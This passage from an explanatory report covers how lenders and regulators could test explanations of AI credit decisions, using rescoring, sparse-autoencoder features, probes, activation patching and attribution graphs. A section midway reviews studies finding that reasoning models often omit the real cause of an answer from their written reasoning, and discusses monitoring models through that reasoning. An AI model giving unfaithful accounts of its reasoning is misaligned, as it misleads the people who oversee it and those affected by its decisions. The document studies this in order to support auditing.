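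Both papers recommend letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, so that the lender doesn't choose the counterfactuals. Huang and Grote would also provide case workers, because few people know which questions to ask. The number has to be limited because someone who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) raises the concern that firms will satisfy European law with explanations that are technically correct and almost useless. A right to see the data and test a few changes would do more to prevent that than a longer list of reasons.

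### From the 64-number summary back to the transactions

Shapley shares for the 64 numbers in Marlow's summary would not help the applicant, because those numbers have no names. Marlow has to go back one stage and treat the transactions as the inputs.

Marlow can start by sorting the transactions into groups with plain names, such as wages, rent, loan repayments, gambling and bank fees. To test a group, it replaces that group's transactions and reruns both networks. Eight groups and the three named inputs can form only 2,048 sets, so Marlow can calculate the exact Shapley shares for a given baseline file.

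Suppose the applicant's wages arrive on irregular dates. If Marlow moves them to the same day each month, the score rises from 570 to 588. Removing the gambling payments instead raises it to 576, and making both changes raises it to 604. The Shapley shares are −23 for the irregular wages and −11 for the gambling. Marlow can write that irregular wage payments lowered the score, and the applicant can check this against their bank statements.

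The way Marlow removes a group can affect the result. If it deletes the wages, the account shows rent going out and nothing coming in. The first network may never have seen an account like that, so a change in the score may only reflect how odd the file is. Changing the dates or substituting the wages of similar approved applicants is usually better. Marlow should try several substitutes and report how much the results vary. It also has to keep the file consistent, because the income column depends on the same wages.

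Every test of this kind needs a control. Marlow can replace the same number of randomly chosen transactions and measure how much the score changes. The 18 points for wages are good evidence if random replacements typically move the score by one or two points, but not if they typically move it by 15.

A firm with access to internals can do this faster by using Integrated Gradients to trace the score back through both networks to every transaction, then adding up the results by group. It should still confirm the result by replacing the group and rescoring. FinRegLab describes a suitable check for named inputs. The lender replaces the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, and confirms that the score improves and that the reason drops down the list. It then repeats this for reasons left off the notice, to see whether replacing the values behind any of them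 would have improved the score more.

The lender chooses the groups, and an examiner should be free to split them. If "shopping" lowered the applicant's score by 25 points, nearly all of that might come from one kind of grocer whose customers mostly share an ethnic origin. Rescoring can show which purchases lowered the score but, as with the two lenders whose scores never differ, it cannot show whether the network combined them into an internal stand-in for ethnic origin.

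### Reasons that a language model writes about its own decision

When a language model recommends refusing a loan, the reasons it writes are easy to produce and will probably read better than anything a lender could assemble from Shapley shares. It is still unclear how often those reasons match what drove the recommendation.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail in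 an explanation is not a sign of honesty. Further training on hard problems raised the rate of mentions at first, but it then levelled off below 30%.

The figures depend heavily on the test. James Chua and Owain Evans, also in 2025, found that DeepSeek R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Neither rate is high enough for a refusal notice. In both experiments the researchers knew the real cause because they had planted it, but a lender usually doesn't know the real cause.

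Later results are more encouraging about monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in July 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written steps. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the reasoning of leading models can detect most properties of interest fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning generally helps.

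These findings support reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour on difficult tasks. They give less support for relying on it in credit decisions, because a model can probably assess a bank statement without writing out any reasoning. The models tested in 2025 are also long out of date. The written reasoning of current models may reflect their actual reasons more fully, but a lender that wants to rely on it should have to show that this is true of its own model on the kind of files it handles.

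The lender can check the model's written reasons with the same method as before. If the model writes that it refused the applicant because of irregular wages, the lender changes the file to show regular wages and runs the model again. It has to run both versions many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If the model refuses the original file in 46 runs out of 50 and the altered file in 12, the test supports the reason. If it still refuses the altered file 45 times, the reason is false or at best minor. The lender should then change facts that the model did not mention, such as the applicant's first name or street. If refusals drop sharply, the written reasons left out something important.

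### What a regulator can demand, and how to catch a bad explanation

A regulator can make all these demands without asking to see the network's weights. But the firm must keep a working copy of the exact system that made each decision, including any network that summarises transactions. If the firm overwrites an old version, nobody can check the reasons given for that version's decisions.

| The firm's explanation | What it should hand over | A check that can expose an error |
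|---|---|---|
| A list of main reasons | The method, baseline and groups, and proof that it chose them in advance | Replace each listed factor with baseline values and rescore, then do the same for unlisted factors |
| A reason with a direction, such as "utilisation too high" | Scores for a range of values | Lower the value in small steps and look for places where the score falls |
| A change that would have led to approval | The altered file | Run it, then make a slightly larger change in the same direction |
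| A reason drawn from transactions | The transactions in each group | Split the group, and compare it with randomly chosen transactions |
| Reasons written by a language model | The full instructions, the model version and its settings | Change the cited fact, then facts it did not cite, with many runs of each |

A firm that lists the main reasons for a decision should also report how much of the shortfall they account for. That figure is meaningful only with a stated baseline, which is another reason to fix one.

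The examiner should choose the cases at random, since a firm can always find a few refusals that it explains well. The sample does not have to be large. If an examiner checks 300 refusals and finds no false reasons, the examiner can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the firm's notices contain a false reason that the checks would catch.

Regulators in Colorado may soon have to settle such details. The state re-enacted its AI law in May 2026 as SB 26-189. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. If the rules don't specify the baseline, two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different main reasons, and both could pass every check in the table.

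## Reading named features out of a network

Rescoring an applicant's file without the gambling payments cannot show whether Marlow's network represents gambling as a concept, or represents some other concept that nobody thought to test. Researchers most often look for such concepts with a sparse autoencoder. If the directions in its dictionary had reliable names, a firm could read an applicant's activation almost like a scorecard.

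### Training a dictionary

Engineers first run the network on a large number of inputs and save its activations at one layer. For each activation x, the autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, in the upper line, turns the activation into a list of strengths f, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder, in the lower line, multiplies each strength by that entry's direction, which is a column of W_d, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. An activation of 4,000 numbers might have a dictionary of a million entries. Training adjusts both tables of weights and both lists of biases to make this quantity small on average:

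‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The right part is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths, each multiplied by the length of its direction dᵢ. Without that factor, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, used this version.

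Without a penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries for every activation, and nobody could read the result. But the penalty also makes the strengths come out too low. If an activation consists of one direction at strength 1 and λ is 0.2, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at a strength of 0.9, where the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. At the correct strength, the error is zero but the penalty is 0.20. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation, a design known as TopK.

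The penalty also influences which directions end up in the dictionary. In the pentagon example, one analyst described the activation as two features at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2. The other described it as one feature, "unstable finances", at strength 1.62, for a penalty of 1.62. If the two features often occur together, training will tend to favour the merged direction. The formula has no term for whether the network uses a direction or whether a person would recognise it.

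### Naming a direction

The entries in a finished dictionary are numbered but not named. To name an entry, software collects the inputs that activate it most and shows them to a language model, which writes a label. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, entry 96089 in a dictionary for the open model Llama-3.1-8B has the label "references to London and its related entities", written by GPT-4o-mini. For Marlow's transaction network, the inputs would be customers' payment histories, so even the labelling would involve processing personal data.

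Suppose Marlow labels a feature "gambling payments" and tests the label on 1,000 new files, of which 100 contain such payments. The feature is active on 50 files, and 45 of those contain gambling payments. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%. An analyst who looked only at files on which the feature was active would think the label was reliable, because they would never see the 55 gambling files it missed.

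Templeton and colleagues tested how well labels fit four hand-picked features by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. Strong activations matched the labels very well, but weak ones matched less closely, and the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to other bridges and tourist attractions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when this feature is active. A lender should take the objection seriously, since an ordinary refused applicant is unlikely to be among any feature's strongest examples.

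Low recall is easier to overlook. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores high on a common automated test, although the feature is inactive for other uses of the word. Their own tests measure how well the label predicts when the feature will be active, whereas Marlow's test measures how well the feature detects gambling. This swaps the meanings of precision and recall, so a firm that reports "97% precision" has to say what it counted.

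Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) report the most direct test for missed cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took 15 texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. The test did not use the feature's label, so a badly worded label could not cause a failure. In a dictionary with a million entries for the open model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they examined had excellent interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the failures were mainly due to the features rather than to poorly generated texts.

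Most features passed this test comfortably. Average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries with a million entries and 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000. But the researchers had to exclude 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries because they were too rare or stopped responding when the text was shortened. The results therefore provide little evidence about features for unusual circumstances, which may be the ones an applicant needs to dispute.

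### Features with arbitrary gaps

Some missed cases follow directly from the sparsity penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and it was active enough to contribute about as much of that component as the general feature normally did. Deleting the "short" feature strongly affected the model's answer about the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

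They call this absorption. It can happen whenever one feature occurs only in the presence of a more general one. For a lender, the general feature might be "missed payment" and the specific one "missed mortgage payment". If their directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, using two entries gives a penalty of 2. A merged entry has strength √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "missed payment" entry does not activate for people who missed a mortgage payment. An analyst who read that entry for such an applicant would wrongly conclude that the network had not registered a missed payment.

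Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. So a firm should test a feature on subtypes of the concept as well as on a random sample of cases, because a feature with 95% recall overall could still fail to detect any applicant with a missed mortgage payment.

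### What the first large dictionaries lacked

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained small dictionaries on small models. Templeton and colleagues then trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

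*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports that the features did not cover everything the model knew. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live entries in the dictionary. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an even chance would therefore require about a billion live entries.

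If a similar rule holds for transaction data, a lender's dictionary will mostly lack entries for whatever is rare among its customers. A missing entry does not show that the network lacks the concept, because the network may still use it by combining several broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City.

To measure what a dictionary loses, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations and replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's rebuilt versions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using rebuilt activations with the damage from setting all activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor dictionary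 gets a high score.

A firm could truthfully report the 98.2% and still leave a regulator with the wrong impression. A more useful measure is how many decisions change when the lender substitutes the rebuilt activations for the originals. If Marlow's applicant scores 570 with the original activation and 605 with the rebuilt one, the dictionary has lost something that decided the case, so no list of its named features could explain the refusal, however good the names are.

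### Repeating the training

Training starts from random weights, so an auditor can repeat it from a different random start and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the model and the data the same. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other, choosing pairs to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less).

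Dictionaries with 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across training runs, compared with 42% for dictionaries with 32,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in each dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. A feature that did not recur could still have a label that scored well. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

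Overlap depends on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. Dictionaries that used the older sparsity penalty agreed with one another more than TopK dictionaries did, and earlier researchers had reported more than 90% overlap for small dictionaries of the older type. This variation is a good reason for regulators to make each firm measure its own overlap rather than assume 30%.

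More recent work suggests that the features that fail to recur matter less to the model on average. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the small model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, with many features appearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, because many unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

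The unstable features were not just noise, though, because different runs found different individual directions within roughly the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most, with little loss of accuracy. A firm could do the same and report, for instance, that it found its gambling feature in 19 of 20 runs.

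Recurrence across training runs would be good evidence that a feature is not an accident of one run, but the feature's label could still be misleading. A small average effect also doesn't prove that unstable features can be ignored in an individual case. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so a feature that has little effect on average across a million files could still have decided the outcome for one of them.

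The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others duplicated information it already held in a different form. The entry for "Einstein" in one dictionary broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for their combinations, such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That is sensible in research, but it would let a firm pick the size at which an embarrassing feature splits into several harmless ones, much as it could choose a baseline after seeing the results.

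*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) notes in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility", so an auditor has to test for both.

### Controls for a convincing label

A label can fit a feature well without showing what the network learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The usual automated interpretability scores were often similar to those for properly trained models. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a good feature for "London" even though the network has learned nothing about London.

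*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026, concludes that such scores do not necessarily distinguish what a network has learned from structure that exists without training. A firm can check this by scrambling its network's weights and repeating the whole procedure. If the scrambled network also yields a convincing "gambling" feature, the label reflects the bank statements more than the model.

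A study of legal concepts shows why a comparison with plain text is also needed. Zhang and Ashley (2026, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*) searched three open language models for 26 fact patterns that lawyers use in trade-secret disputes, such as whether the owner took security measures. They used about 7,900 short invented passages and measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a passage with the pattern above one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At the middle layer they examined, the best single feature for each pattern scored about 0.95 on average, compared with less than 0.6 for five features chosen at random.

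Those results are impressive, but a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words was nearly perfect on the same passages, so the features may track typical wording instead of the legal concept. In one model, a single feature was the best indicator both that someone could reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant had actually done so. A court would treat those as very different facts, just as "at risk of missing payments" and "missed payments" are very different in a loan file. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether altering the features changed the models' outputs, so the study does not show whether the models use the information a classifier can read from them.

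### Dictionaries against simple probes

When a firm already knows which concept it is looking for, it can train a probe on labelled examples instead. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe limited to one dictionary entry did not fit even the training examples. A probe with about twenty entries fitted them well, but did distinctly worse than the whole-activation probe on new kinds of request.

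The team also trained probes on activations rebuilt from the dictionary. These probes did worse on the new kinds of request than probes trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost relevant information. The researchers then made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Chanin and colleagues had similarly found that none of the dictionaries they compared had features as accurate as a probe at identifying first letters.

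Some studies favour dictionaries, but the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the method they are compared with. One study reported that classifiers built on dictionary features beat classifiers that saw only the activation at the last token. In another study, the apparent advantage shrank when the competing probe could use activations from the whole text. A firm can make its dictionary look better by comparing it with a weak probe, so an examiner should ask for a comparison with a well-tuned probe that uses the same labelled examples. The survey recommends starting with such a probe whenever the target is known.

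Defenders of sparse autoencoders accept much of this but reply that critics have tested them on the wrong job. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this case in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A dictionary of features can reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label, which a probe can't do, and it doesn't have to be complete to do so. In 2025, for instance, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to generate hypotheses about which properties of a headline make people click on it, then tested those hypotheses on separate data.

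This reply is convincing, and the method would be valuable in lending. Marlow could rank its features by how strongly they are associated with refusals and discover that one near the top responds to payments at money-transfer shops, which nobody there had thought to test. It could then replace those payments in the file and rescore it to find out whether they matter. If they do, the result holds whether or not another dictionary would have contained the same feature. But if the dictionary turns up nothing suspicious, Marlow has learned very little, because the concept may be rare, absorbed, or spread over several entries.

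### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools don't use a dictionary but instead give an activation to a language model, which describes it or answers questions about it. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained such models in December 2025 and called them activation oracles. The oracles could recover facts a model had learned in further training, even when the facts did not appear in the prompt. On four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals.

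Neuronpedia lists the natural-language autoencoder among its new tools. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

These tools could help an investigator decide what to test, but they are easy to misuse because their output reads like an explanation. In September 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues showed that describing models could do well on popular tests without access to any activations from the model under study. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study. Such a tool might detect a payday loan in an applicant's activation and add that the applicant is struggling with rent, only because the two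 often go together.

Rebuilding the activation makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because an invented detail can survive if it doesn't make the rebuilt version less accurate. A firm should therefore repeat the exercise with another applicant's activation, and again with the original file but no activation. If the description stays much the same, it did not come from the network's internals. If it changes as it should, the firm can test each statement by altering the file.

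### From a name to a claim

A feature's name is a hypothesis, and the evidence it needs depends on what the firm wants to say. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for several kinds of claim. Applied to Marlow's gambling feature, their scheme looks like this:

| Marlow's claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to gambling payments | A selection of files on which it is active | Correct predictions on new files with and without gambling | It also ignores similar payments, such as video games, and covers every type of gambling |
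| The feature predicts refusals | A correlation in the data used to find it | Correct predictions on new files, compared with a sensible alternative | The alternative had the same labelled data, and Marlow has ruled out other explanations |
| The feature affects the score | It is often active when scores are low | Altering it changes the score as predicted | The result survives controls for rebuilding errors and for other routes through the network |

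A claim of presence combines the top and bottom rows, because the model must both represent the concept and use it. The best-known demonstration that a model uses a feature is from Anthropic, whose researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output when amplified far beyond its normal range. Marlow, however, needs to know what a feature does at the strength it has when the model processes an applicant's file.

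To find out, Marlow has to change the feature without disturbing the rest of the activation. Suppose it replaces the activation with the rebuilt version and the score drops from 570 to 560. It then sets the gambling feature to zero, and the score rises to 566. Compared with the original 570, it looks as if removing gambling had hurt the applicant. The mistake is that the rebuilt version also leaves out everything the dictionary failed to capture. Marlow should instead keep the original activation and subtract only the gambling feature's contribution:

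x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

If the score now rises to 576, the feature had lowered this applicant's score by six points. Marlow got the same score by deleting the gambling payments from the file, and this agreement between two quite different tests supports the feature's name. Marlow should also subtract random directions of the same size, because the six-point change is meaningful only if those barely move the score.

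An edit can change a model's answer by a route that the model does not normally use, as in an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. The edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally dormant. Removing a feature may also do nothing even if the model uses it, because others compensate, as with the six neurons behind the article "an". A claim that a feature is present can therefore be well supported for the files and edits that a firm has tested, but it is weaker beyond them.

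A feature is more useful for finding the reasons to give in a refusal notice than as a reason itself. "Feature 8,112 was active" has the same defect as "coordinate 41 was low", and an unproven name for the feature does not fix it. Marlow can use the feature to find the payments involved, confirm their effect by rescoring the file, and cite the payments.

Current dictionaries cannot support a claim that they list all of a network's features. They rebuild activations imperfectly, tend to lack rare concepts, and would contain different entries if the firm trained them again. A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but introduces merged features and lowers sensitivity. Nor can anyone check a dictionary for omissions, because there is no agreed list of true features.

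Marlow can make a narrower statement about the score. Suppose it names six features and sets them to values typical of applicants who barely passed, and the score rises from 570 to 588. Marlow can then say that these features account for 18 of the 30 points the applicant lacked, and that it cannot name the source of the other 12. A regulator can check the 18-point figure, and it is more useful than an assurance that the list is complete.

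### What the firm should submit

A regulator should treat any statement about a named feature as unsupported unless the firm submits the following with it:

- the exact version of the model, the layer, the data used to train the dictionary, its size and its sparsity setting, along with any other sizes the firm tried;
- the label, how the firm arrived at it, and examples from the whole range of strengths, including randomly chosen weak ones;
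- precision and recall on new files, with separate figures for subtypes of the concept and for similar things that the feature should ignore;
- the share of training runs in which the feature reappeared, and the rule for counting two features as the same;
- the share of decisions that change when rebuilt activations replace the originals, and the change in score for the applicant in question;
- the effect of altering the feature at its actual strength, next to the effect of random directions of the same size;
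- results for a scrambled copy of the network, for a classifier that uses only the raw inputs, and for a well-tuned probe.

The firm should also hand over the dictionary, so that an examiner can run the tests on files the firm did not choose. Repeated training will probably cost the most. A firm that only wants to show that its model represents a known concept, such as gambling, can avoid it by using a probe and an intervention. The firm would still need new test files, subtypes and random controls, but it would not have to defend a million other dictionary entries that it never intended to cite.

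## Tracing how features lead to a decision

Subtracting the gambling feature raised the score of Marlow's applicant by six points, which shows that the feature lowers the score but not how. A claim about mechanism has to describe the steps in between, for example that the network detects falling wages and the scorer penalises them more when utilisation is high. Such a claim can be wrong even if every score it predicts is right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between matching a model's outputs and matching its internal steps. Only an explanation that matched the steps could distinguish the two lenders whose scores never differ.

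A circuit is the set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### Removing and swapping activations

The crudest intervention sets part of an activation to zero. Activation patching instead runs the model on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other. Marlow already has a suitable pair: the applicant's file, x, which scores 570, and a copy with the wages moved to the same day each month, x′, which scores 588. It runs x′ and records the activation of one component k, such as a feature or a layer. It then runs x, overwrites k with the recorded value and lets the rest of the computation continue. The effect of k is

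Δ(k) = s(x, with aₖ(x) replaced by aₖ(x′)) − s(x)

where s is the score and aₖ is the activation of k. If the patched run scores 582, the effect is 12 points, or two-thirds of the 18 points that irregular wages cost this applicant. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a general version of this formula for any measure of the output. They warn that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of components, and that an unnatural second input can produce spurious effects.

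Patching works in both directions. Copying the regular-wage value into the applicant's run tests whether a component is necessary for the penalty. Copying the applicant's value into the regular-wage run tests whether the component is sufficient to cause it. Suppose information about wages reaches the score by two routes, A and B, and an auditor patches only route A:

| Test of route A | Score before | Score after, if either route alone causes the penalty | Score after, if the penalty needs both routes |
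|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: regular-wage values go into the applicant's run | 570 | 570, so A is not necessary | 588, so A is necessary |
| Sufficiency: the applicant's values go into the regular-wage run | 588 | 570, so A is sufficient | 588, so A is not sufficient |

If either route alone is enough to cause the penalty, an auditor who ran only the necessity test would conclude that route A does nothing. Anyone who tested the six neurons behind the article "an" one at a time would have made the same mistake.

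Removing any part of a network tends to do some damage, so a necessity test also needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use this measure:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set has the same size and mix of components as the circuit. Suppose the intact model is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

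However, a random control does not catch every false lead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so the model relied on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Zeroing a similar component in Marlow's network could change the score a lot even if the component did not explain any individual refusal. To explain an individual decision, a firm should therefore swap a component's values between realistic files as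 well as zeroing it.

### Attribution graphs

Someone has to guess which components to patch. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that suggests candidates by mapping the computation for one input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute model in which a large dictionary of features replaces the original's neurons. For a given input, the direct effects between features are simple sums, so software can calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows.

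The substitute only approximates the original model. The largest one for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. If a layer outputs 10 and the features add up to 7, the error term is 3. With these terms, the substitute's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt. The match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that a firm's diagram is right. The error terms also have no interpretation and no incoming arrows, so nobody can trace them back.

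The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test this path, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found using a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but the graph also had connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes.

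Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. Completeness is the average share of each point's input that does not come from error, with more weight on influential points. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the network's input. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from error, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the applicant's transactions and 20% from error. Completeness is 80%, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Adding another step with 20% error would lower replacement to 51% but leave completeness at 80%. A firm that quotes only completeness can therefore make a long chain look better explained than it is.

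One of Anthropic's example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Before showing such graphs to anyone, analysts usually delete minor features and group similar ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adapts both scores to these simplified graphs, counting only what flows through the grouped features. A forum post about the same approach, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports averages of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on two standard examples about capitals, which means the simplified graphs left out almost half of the influence even for simple questions.

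Later figures are higher, though they come from small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for this method, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used different prompts and a different model, so the rise from 50% does not measure progress. Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of how often the graphs lead to a satisfying account.

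High scores would still not prove that the substitute works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The evidence therefore supports claims about two neighbouring steps better than claims about a path through the whole network, which a lender would need to connect a transaction to a score.

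The graphs also omit some steps by design. They treat the model's attention, which moves information from one token to another, as given. When Claude correctly chose 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had picked up the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option as correct. The graphs leave out inactive features too. If a lender's model refused someone a loan partly because a "regular saving" feature failed to activate, an ordinary attribution graph would not show that reason.

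### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several different circuits in a network may each reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A lender could use this rule to flag files in which a payslip or a bank deposit, but not both, shows a job. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right answer when run alone, and each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average.

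For the lender's rule, one reading might be "at least one document shows a job, but not both". Another might be "a payslip without a deposit, or a deposit without a payslip". Both are correct for every file, but they describe different intermediate steps. In further experiments, the number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. It fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, so the problem could be milder in models that do many things.

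Language models can also have more than one circuit for the same decision. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit got every test sentence right with the rest of the model switched off, although the two shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. Each also appeared necessary, because the model did no better than guessing between the two names when either was missing. The paper includes a mathematical argument that superposition naturally produces such alternatives.

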